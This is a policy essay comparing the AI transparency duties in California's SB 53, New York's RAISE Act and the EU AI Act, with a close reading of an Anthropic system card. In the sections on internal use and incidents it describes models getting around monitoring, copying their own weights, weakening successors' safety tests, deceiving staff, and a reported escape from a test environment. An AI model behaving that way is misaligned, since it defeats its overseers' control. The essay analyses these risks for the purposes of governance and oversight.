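Fixed thresholds can become outdated in either direction. CSIS points out that models just above 10^26 might prove safe for months, while better training methods might give smaller models the same abilities as today's frontier models. The second possibility is worse for the public because a dangerous model could then have no public safety documents. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might need another law. Newsom made much the same point when he vetoed SB 1047, and it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

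Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's output, can produce a capable model with relatively little compute. Suppose the largest model in the table generates 10^12 tokens of private text to train a model with 2 × 10^10 parameters. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, and generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24. The Commission counts both, but not the 1.2 × 10^26 operations that trained the large model, so the small model stays well below the EU threshold even if it gains much of the large one's ability. The Commission could still designate the small model, but California and New York could not.

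New York's original bill had a clause covering some distilled models. CSIS links the clause to concern about R1, a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and suggests that legislators dropped it because other techniques might also produce small but powerful models. That was a good reason to broaden the clause, but the final act doesn't include a broader version.

The state laws give no special treatment to developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, since it lets others copy and modify the model. The EU AI Act exempts some open-source developers from preparing technical documentation, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

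The three laws are much less likely to cover people who modify these models. The state definitions appear to require that a developer itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest model in the table, that would be 4 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the one-third threshold. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute, so someone who did this and republished the model might have no duties under any of the three laws.

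Developers based abroad can still be covered. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and Morrison Foerster thinks SB 53 may reach developers outside California because it sets no geographical limit. The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and a developer based elsewhere must usually appoint a representative in the EU. If the original developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there takes on the developer's duties instead. A foreign model is more likely to fall outside the state laws because it is small than because it is foreign. None of the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations was Chinese.

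A right-to-know law can have thresholds and still follow the principle of covering everyone who creates the hazard. The 1986 act has them too, and it exempts small manufacturers from its release form. Compute is a practical threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins and has little room to argue about what it means. But the state laws fall short of the principle because they excuse developers with less revenue from publishing anything about catastrophic risk, even if their models exceed the compute threshold. Dropping the revenue test for frameworks and risk summaries would fix this without affecting anyone who trains smaller models. Covering dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations would require something like the EU's power to designate them.

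## What companies must publish

Both state laws require companies to publish two main documents, a frontier AI framework and a transparency report. The EU AI Act itself requires companies to publish only a summary of training content, although those that sign the voluntary code of practice also promise to publish some safety information under certain conditions.

### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature listed ten subjects for the framework. The developer must describe how it approaches:

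1. building national and international standards, and the industry's agreed best practices, into the framework;
2. setting and testing thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards that match the test results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
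6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organising its internal governance so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

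Subjects 2 to 4 are the core. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for those abilities, adds safeguards if the model has them, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Anthropic, for instance, has one threshold for models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help make new ones.

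Subject 6 gives the company some control over its own duties. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase. The framework need only describe how the company decides whether a model qualifies, so a company that sets a high threshold will publish fewer reports.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore lower its safety requirements and work under the new ones for a month before anyone outside the company knew. SB 53 does not require it to mark the changes or keep the old version online, so readers may need a saved copy to compare the two. The justification is still valuable because it records the company's reasons at the time.

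Such changes are likely to be common, because companies revise their thresholds as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### The transparency report

The basic report, which even a smaller frontier developer must publish, has seven basic items, such as the model's release date and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of four more things:

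- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

SB 53 requires "summaries," which lets the company decide much of what to include. The law does not list any tests that the company must run or require it to publish data, and a company that used no outside evaluators could say so in a single sentence. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports, but expressly does not require it.

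The company can publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to raise concerns before people start using the model. The eleven items also don't include the amount of computing used in training. If a model comes out with no report, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the company broke the law or the model fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### New York's version

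New York copied the ten subjects, the 30-day rule, the seven basic items and the four summaries almost word for word. The most interesting difference is that California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it.

Under New York's wording, a company must describe in detail how it handles outside testing, which presumably means explaining who does the testing, when, and with what access. California requires a company to describe only its approach, which it could do in a paragraph of general principles. Business groups that opposed SB 53 had thanked California's legislators for amendments that changed the level of detail required in the framework, and New York's wording restores some of what those amendments removed. The new office in the Department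 of Financial Services (DFS), or a court, will decide how much detail is enough. Since a company is likely to write one framework for both states, Californians may also benefit from the stricter wording.

New York will also require large developers to disclose who owns them. A privately held company must give the DFS office the names of everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, it need only name owners of 50% or more. Developers must file this ownership statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years.

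It is less clear whether the public will see the owners' names. The office's public list of developers will leave out their contact details, but the act does not expressly require the list to include owners. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's freedom of information law, but not ownership statements. Anyone could therefore request an ownership statement under that law, and the office would need another legal ground to refuse.

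The office could also make the published documents more uniform, since its power to add publication requirements seems to cover a common format for frameworks. DWT notes that DFS has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. That is some reason to expect it to use this power.

### What the EU makes public

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The AI Office issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. In it, developers report the kinds and approximate amounts of training data, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed material, data from their own users or text generated by other models. Developers that collected data from the web must also list the domains that supplied the most content, normally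 the top 10%. The template also covers how developers respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal material.

This is the most standardised public document in any of the three regimes. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data enforce their rights, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk. It gives the amounts of data only in very broad ranges. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so all three imaginary models in the previous section would fall into it, although one took more than ten times as much computing to train as another.

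The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice commits a company to publish summarised versions of its safety framework and model reports "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The company can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

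The condition makes the duty weaker than California's. SB 53 requires publication for every new frontier model, whereas a company that has signed the code can argue that publishing a particular report would not reduce risk. The code also excuses a company from publishing a summary for a model that meets the code's definition of being as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The AI Office receives the full reports in any case, so the condition affects the public far more than it affects officials.

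A company can sign one chapter of the code without signing the others. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise to publish. Meta had refused to sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act, but it has not promised under the code to publish anything about safety. The transparency chapter covers technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

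### A duty to describe, with no standard to meet

The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the SB 53 bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. Neither the final law nor New York's act specifies an acceptable level of risk, which tests to run or what result counts as a pass.

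Two imaginary companies could both describe how they approach thresholds for biological weapons risk, one much more specifically than the other. Company A promises to run a laboratory trial with 100 novices before each release, and to hold the model back if novices using it do significantly better than those using only a search engine. Company B writes that senior staff will consider the evidence on biological risk and apply suitable safeguards.

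SB 53 also requires each company to comply with its own framework. Company A breaks the law if it skips a trial, but Company B could probably do anything short of ignoring the subject altogether without clearly breaking its promise. The duty to comply is one of the law's best features because it makes voluntary promises binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's demand for detail works against this incentive, and business customers who want to see a serious safety policy might too.

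There is a reasonable case for leaving the standards out. AEI prefers compulsory disclosure to detailed rules as a first step, because advances in AI would soon make the rules outdated. If a legislature had written specific tests into law in 2025, companies might now have to run tests that every new model passes or that nobody considers informative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices and to disclose the evidence behind them. The guide treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make.

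This argument is stronger against requiring standard tests than against requiring standard reporting. A state could let each company choose its biological tests and still require all of them to report how many people took part, what help the comparison group had, which safeguards were on and what result would have stopped the release. The legislature seems to have wanted something like this. It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the sections that bind companies only list subjects to cover.

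### Redactions and omissions

Both state laws let a developer redact parts of a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The developer must keep the full text for five years.

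The company does not have to give the redacted text to anyone. The 1986 chemical law requires a company to justify its secrecy to the Environmental Protection Agency and lets anyone challenge it, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar procedure. The Attorney General might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, since the five-year rule requires the company to keep it, but no official routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. The two laws also permit redactions on much wider grounds than the chemical law, which allows trade-secret claims only for the specific identity of a substance.

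A company may seldom need to redact anything, because it has to publish only a summary of its test results. Suppose that in a test of a new model, three novices out of ten completed a dangerous laboratory step with its help, compared with one in ten without it. The company could write that the model gave "limited" help and leave out the numbers. Readers would see no redaction and no justification for one. The chemical release form, by contrast, has a space for each figure, so a missing one is obvious. The ban on materially misleading statements limits how vague a summary can be, but a vague summary is not necessarily misleading.

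Tightening the redaction rule alone would therefore achieve little. A list of facts that companies must publish would do more, because a company would then have to redact any listed fact it wanted to withhold and explain why.

### One system card, item by item

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, a long technical document that many developers publish with a new model. SB 53 lets a company include its transparency report in such a document without indicating which parts the law requires. The table sorts some of the contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) by their apparent status under SB 53. Some classifications are debatable because they depend on how Anthropic's framework defines its assessments.

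| What Anthropic reports | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Its website and the date | Required of every frontier developer |
| It treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones | Required, as the result of a catastrophic risk assessment |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) is low | Required |
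| It sees no indication that the model can develop new offensive cyber capabilities | Required where it bears on cyberattacks without human oversight |
| Extra biological safeguards, and a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass safeguards | Required where they are steps taken to follow the framework |
| Outside tests gave results consistent with its own on AI research ability | Outside evaluators' involvement required; their findings voluntary |
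| Results on child safety, mental health, elections and political even-handedness | Voluntary |
| Improvements in coding and professional work | Voluntary |

The voluntary material includes unfavorable results. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) without the extra safeguards used in the public product, and it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it did worse than Claude Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations. Another company could probably leave similar findings out of its report without breaking the law, at least where they do not bear on catastrophic risk.

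The item on outside evaluators would reveal little if a company said only that they were involved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two organisations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. According to METR (2026), its evaluation was preliminary, used five tasks over ten business days, and mainly asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Someone who read only that METR had tested the model might assume that it had checked the conclusions about weapons or misalignment.

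Several important things remain hard for an outsider to learn, including what "low" risk means. The system card refers readers to the August risk report, where Anthropic builds its case from numbered claims, including that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This is much more argument than SB 53 requires. But the law sets no common scale for such words, so another company's "low" could mean a different level of risk.

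The findings on weapons are also hard to judge without knowing where Anthropic drew its line and whether it drew it in the right place. Anthropic reasoned partly that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. To follow this reasoning, a reader needs Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. That card covers two versions of one model, and the version for general use has extra safeguards.

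It is also unclear which of Anthropic's promises are legally binding. The company assesses its models under two documents: its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it regards as voluntary, and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote in late 2025 to comply with SB 53. The duty to comply applies to the frontier AI framework, so a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not enforceable under that duty, even if that policy is better known.

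Anthropic's risk report goes further on internal use than the public disclosures the law requires. It has sections on unreleased models and on the review before a model is used internally, though its contents page identifies one model only as "Model 2".

### How published documents score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

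Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. SB 53 would not clearly require a company to do any of these things. The ten subjects it requires companies to address include thresholds, but a company can describe a threshold in words, without numbers or a commitment to pause.

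The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents and operating data from which to calculate risks. AI has no comparable record, so a company could reasonably argue that a precise risk figure would be misleading. But the lack of data does not excuse the lack of any commitment to pause, since a company can decide in advance what would make it stop without knowing how likely that is.

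*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing, risks and the effects of models after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

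IBM's result suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM's models are much smaller than those at the frontier and it may have fewer secrets to protect. xAI's result is more worrying because Epoch AI's estimates placed it among the few companies clearly above the states' computing threshold. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The EU's summary now covers part of the information on training data, but SB 53's transparency report covers none of these subjects in any depth.

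Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so they are a baseline, not a measure of compliance. They had to rely mostly on what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent safety practices would score badly if its published framework was thin, and a company would score too well if it described practices it did not follow.

### Who can use these documents

The seven basic items are easy for the public to understand, but they contain no information about danger. The documents that cover danger are long and technical, and neither state requires a plain-language summary. Anthropic's system card opens with a summary, but it uses labels such as "CB-1" and "CB-2" for weapons thresholds, and a newcomer would struggle to judge whether a model in the first category is a reason to worry.

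Journalists can get more out of the laws, mainly by following one company over time. Companies must justify changes to their frameworks and explain their redactions, which gives reporters specific things to ask about. Reporters can also compare a company's conduct with its framework. If the company promised outside testing and its next transparency report describes none, the discrepancy is newsworthy and may be a violation.

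Specialists will learn the most, especially from companies that publish more than they must. They can judge whether a test was sensible and whether the conclusion follows from the result. But a summary may not give them enough detail to repeat the test, or to tell whether two companies' results differ because of their models or just their methods.

For all readers, the documents are least useful for comparing companies. The Assembly committee observed that model cards vary widely in detail, which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. A company that reports twenty problems may look worse than one that tested for only five. In *GPT 5.5*, a 2026 review of an OpenAI release, the blogger thezvi called the system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". SB 53 allows both styles, as long as each document contains the required summaries.

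The state laws therefore make disclosures only partly comparable by the standard of the chemical release form. Readers can expect the same ten subjects in every framework and the same four summaries in every large developer's report, which is an improvement on a purely voluntary system. But there are no common definitions, methods or units for the information within them. A shared template, perhaps from New York's DFS office, would help both journalists and specialists and make it easier for them to explain the results to everyone else.

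### Cost and exposed secrets

Business groups objected to SB 53 partly because its disclosures might expose confidential information. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, CalChamber and two technology trade associations argued that it would be better to exempt trade secrets, cybersecurity information and other confidential material from disclosure than to make developers justify redactions. They also considered it unnecessary for developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state every three months.

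The strongest part of this objection concerns security. A company that published the exact prompts that got past its biological safeguards would be giving instructions to the people those safeguards are meant to stop. The letter cites the California working group, which advised that specific details of vulnerabilities should go first to those who can fix them. But in the same passage, the group said that companies can publish general details of risks without undermining security. SB 53 is broadly consistent with that advice, since it requires summaries and allows redactions for cybersecurity and public safety.

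A justified redaction at least lets readers know that the company has withheld something, and roughly why. Under the groups' alternative, the law would not require confidential material, so companies would decide privately what counted as confidential, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

The legislature found that the major developers already routinely wrote and published frameworks. Anthropic told the committee in a letter that its rivals Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies and still competed vigorously. This is good evidence that these companies can afford the work and do not think it would ruin their trade secrets. It is weaker evidence about companies that had published little and would have to start from scratch, but the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

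OpenAI went further in August 2026, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A large company can have selfish reasons to support regulation, since new rules may burden smaller rivals more. Even so, it is difficult to argue that the current publication duties are too expensive when a company bound by the law asks for a stronger one.

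## What only governments see, and what they later release

Companies that build frontier models are usually the first to use them. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the models a company uses internally to be mostly more capable than the ones it sells, and some to run with fewer safeguards, especially during tests. California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of this internal use, but only to a state office. The EU's AI Office also receives far more information about the most capable models than the public does.

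### Reports on internal use

Under SB 53, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. For example, a new model allowed to write and run code on the company's research computers might get around the software that monitors it, copy its own weights to another machine, or weaken the safety tests for its successor. The developer must send a summary every three months unless it tells the office in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. The law gives Cal OES no express power to refuse that schedule, so a company that preferred to report once a year would only need to be able to defend a year as reasonable.

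The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require developers to send the same summaries to the new DFS office from January 2027. A developer can ask for a different schedule in New York too, but the office has to agree to it.

Companies must summarise "any" assessment of the risks from internal use, but neither state lists what an assessment must examine or how often a company must make one. The company's published framework has to cover internal use, and the company has to follow its framework, so it can't ignore the subject. But if the framework promises only one short assessment a year, the company will have only that to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report begins only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or to do it less rigorously.

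An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use on their own websites, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would also have had to state their reporting schedule, in days, in their public safety protocols. They could have redacted sensitive passages on the same terms as in the final law. By September, the bill required a confidential summary instead of a public assessment, and developers no longer had to publish the schedule. As a result, outsiders may be unable to tell when a summary is due or whether the company sent it.

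Cal OES collects the summaries through a secure online portal. The agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page repeats the statute's sentence about them and adds no guidance on length or content, so officials may have as much trouble comparing companies as readers of the published frameworks do.

### Model reports and technical documentation in the EU

Signatories of the EU code of practice send the AI Office full model reports, which are much more detailed than anything California or New York requires a company to send to an official.

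The technical documentation that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models mostly stays with the company. Under the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory records the information in a standard form but gives it to the AI Office only on request, and the office can request only what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. The office may never ask for the documentation of an ordinary model that has caused no trouble. National regulators can also get information through such requests, for instance to check a high-risk system that one company built on another's model.

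### What a records request would get

Suppose a journalist asks each government for everything it holds on the risks of one company's newest model.

SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and reports from covered employees from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law, so a journalist could not obtain them through a records request. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits. Its one-sentence justification in SB 53 is that these documents "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold dangerous passages, but the exemption covers whole documents, including harmless pages. Cal OES must also limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

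A better request might ask for records about the summaries, such as a company's letter choosing its own reporting schedule or a list of the dates the summaries arrived. The exemption doesn't clearly cover these records, and either could show that a company had reported late or not at all, without revealing anything about its models. Cal OES might still refuse, but it would need another ground for doing so.

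New York's legislators plainly meant to exempt internal-use reports from disclosure, as California does, but they appear to have made a drafting mistake. The RAISE Act exempts internal-use reports "pursuant to" section 1421 from the state's Freedom of Information Law, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption does not cover them. A refusal is still the most likely result, because a court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, and the office could also try the Freedom of Information Law's general exceptions. The exemption for incident reports does not have this flaw.

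Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects several interests, including trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need them. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but a document might no longer exist when a historian or an injured person asks for it years later.

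Alongside this duty there is Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on public access to documents. As quoted in a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, it requires EU institutions to refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. So the journalist could argue that the public's interest in a model report outweighs the harm, an argument that SB 53 does not allow. The argument might not succeed. *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (Wyatt, 2019) critically examines how the court has interpreted this test, and its title suggests that the test gives requesters little help.

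The closest precedent is a journalist's request to the European Commission for the social network X's first risk report. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to assess the risks of its service every year and report to the Commission. The journalist asked for the report in September 2023, two weeks after the Commission received it. The Commission refused that November, saying it had to protect X's commercial interests. The journalist asked for a review, and the Commission refused again in June 2024. By then it was investigating X, and it argued that it could presume such reports confidential without assessing this one individually.

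The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found that this blanket presumption was maladministration. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had recommended that the Commission go through the report and release as much as it could. The Commission refused, saying, among other things, that releasing parts of the report could bring legal challenges from X and undermine the Commission's dialogue with the company. It also classed the wish to scrutinise X as a private interest. When the case closed in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request, the journalist had only a redacted version that X itself had since published.

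A request for a model report would start from a weaker position. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms publish their risk reports, and the AI Act has no such requirement for model reports. The Commission's general approach has also become more restrictive. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the Commission's 2024 rules list types of document that officials can presume to be confidential, and require the requester to show an overriding public interest.

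Some of the Ombudsman's reasoning would still apply to AI. Companies have a legal duty to cooperate with the Commission, so they are unlikely to stop cooperating because part of a report becomes public. The Ombudsman also cited the pace of AI development as a reason the public needs timely information about the risks of large platforms. These arguments might eventually persuade a court, but a journalist on a deadline would probably be refused. A request for information about factory emissions would have a better chance because the Aarhus Convention has a special rule on emissions data, while none of the AI laws has a similar rule for catastrophic risk.

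All of these secrecy rules bind officials, so they don't stop a company from publishing its own internal-use summary. Anthropic already discusses unreleased models in its public risk report. A journalist who wants such a summary may have the best chance of getting it by asking the company.

### Sharing between governments

Other officials may also have trouble seeing the documents. Arnold and Llerena wrote their article in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. They argue that reports on internal use are worth little unless they reach someone who can act on them. Most of the work for a company is in producing the information, and sharing it takes little extra effort so long as it stays confidential. States often lack the expertise and resources to handle threats to national security, so the federal government will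 usually have to take the lead. Yet some state laws restrict sharing information from internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since those assessments may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

The text of SB 53 largely supports their complaint. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the clause allowing this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Sharing the summaries isn't banned outright, and a federal specialist arguably has a "specific need to know". But "personnel" more naturally means the staff of Cal OES, and a cautious official would probably not share the summaries outside the agency.

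This could make the law harder to enforce. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to send a compliant summary, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES show the Attorney General what the company sent. Legislators also have no clear way to see the summaries, and neither does the Department of Technology, which advises them on whether to update the law's definitions. SB 53 is harder to defend as a source of evidence for later rules if the people writing those rules can't read the summaries.

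New York avoided most of this problem. Its office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. DWT notes that the office has discretion over sharing the incident reports, so federal officials have no right to them.

Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office may soon hold information that matters to American security. Under such an agreement, federal officials might find it easier to get information about a Californian company's model from the Commission than from California's government.

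Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. That is a reason to handle documents securely and keep the list of recipients short, but hardly a reason to leave out the state's own Attorney General.

### The annual reports

Some of what the state offices learn will come back out in annual reports.

| Author | First report | Contents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | From 1 January 2027 | Anonymised and aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed | Legislature and Governor |
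| California Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 | The same for reports from covered employees, the staff who work on the risk of such incidents | Legislature and Governor |
| New York's DFS office | From 1 January 2028 | The same for incidents, with recommended changes to the act, relevant developments and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees |

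None of these reports was due by early December 2026, and none appears to have been published. The Cal OES page on the law listed no annual report in August. California's reports may come later than January 1, 2027, because SB 53 requires them "beginning" on that date and sets no deadline within the year.

Neither state expressly requires the offices to publish their annual reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assumed in September 2025 that California's would be public. The exemption from the Public Records Act covers the companies' and employees' reports, not the annual ones, so a journalist should be able to get a copy even if Cal OES doesn't put it online.

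California's biggest gap is that neither annual report has to cover internal use unless it led to a critical safety incident or an employee's complaint. A company could send Cal OES four summaries a year describing a steadily growing risk, and the law would not require anyone to tell the public, even in aggregate. New York's office could disclose such a trend because it has the power to report anything relevant to safety.

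Anonymity will be difficult to preserve with so few companies. SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized", but the Assembly committee expected the reports to conceal which developer an incident involved. Suppose the law covers five companies, and one of them reports that a model deceived its staff and switched off its own monitoring. Other developers would want to know the month, the task the model was doing and how the staff found out. But many readers could use those details to identify the company, because they would know roughly what each one was testing at the time. The other four companies could do so even more easily, since each could rule itself out. If Cal OES removed all the details, readers would learn only that one incident of a certain kind had occurred.

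Aggregation normally solves this problem by combining many cases, but there may be few to combine, since three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies have to report only disasters, the government and the public will learn little new from a reporting law. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died, newspapers would probably name the company long before Cal OES described the case without naming it. The 1986 chemical law doesn't have this problem because its release forms identify each factory.

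Anonymity is much easier to justify in the Attorney General's report. A company may have only a few employees working on a particular risk, so naming the company and the subject of a complaint could identify the person who made it.

Even in a cautious report, Cal OES could state how many incident reports it received, how many arrived on time, how many concerned internal use and what it did about them. Several serious incidents became public in 2026, so a report of no critical safety incidents would show that the state's definition had missed them or that companies had not reported them. The offices could also combine several years of reports, which would protect companies better but make the information older.

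Federal rules could eventually leave Cal OES with even less to report. If Cal OES approves a federal reporting standard as at least equivalent to California's, developers can choose to follow it instead, even if it doesn't require them to report anything to California. New York would still require copies of their federal reports. Davis Polk noted that no such federal standard yet existed.

### When secrecy is justified

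The best argument for confidentiality is that attackers can read public documents too. A thorough assessment of internal use might reveal which actions the company's monitoring fails to catch, or which computers hold the weights of an unreleased model, and these details would be more useful to a thief than to almost any other reader.

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and much else, and had told the US government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked the companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, did not announce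 a pause. It said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Publishing full details of a practical attack on a widely used encryption method could do real harm, because replacing the method can take years and any criminal or intelligence service could use the attack in the meantime. None of the three laws clearly requires companies to publish such findings, or even to report them. A discovery that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. A company might include the discovery in an internal-use summary if it thought the discovery raised the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Cal OES would then hold a document on a subject that the National Security Agency reportedly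 wanted to keep within a small team, and the office's strict limits on access would seem sensible.

The two companies still told the public that the weaknesses existed, how serious they considered them and what they were doing about them, without giving attackers a method. A public summary of an internal-use assessment could do roughly the same. The public can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, but independent cryptographers could if they saw the findings in confidence and published only their conclusion. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, the people who have to replace the vulnerable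 systems need some warning.

Another argument for confidentiality is that publicity may make companies less candid. A company that expects its risk assessment to reach the news may have its lawyers write it, or may test less. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that voluntary disclosure exposes open companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. They suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some of what they report, so that the law doesn't punish those that look for problems.

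This is a serious objection to publishing the summaries under SB 53 as it stands, because the company largely decides how much to assess. It would be less serious if the law set minimum requirements for the assessments, since a company could not then avoid unfavourable findings by not looking for them. Keeping the summaries secret also doesn't guarantee that companies will be candid, as the example of American hospital errors showed.

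Openness can also produce better analysis. Arnold and Llerena found that many of the most useful questions after the July incident came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, most of them outside government. A confidential summary read by a few people at Cal OES would not get that scrutiny.

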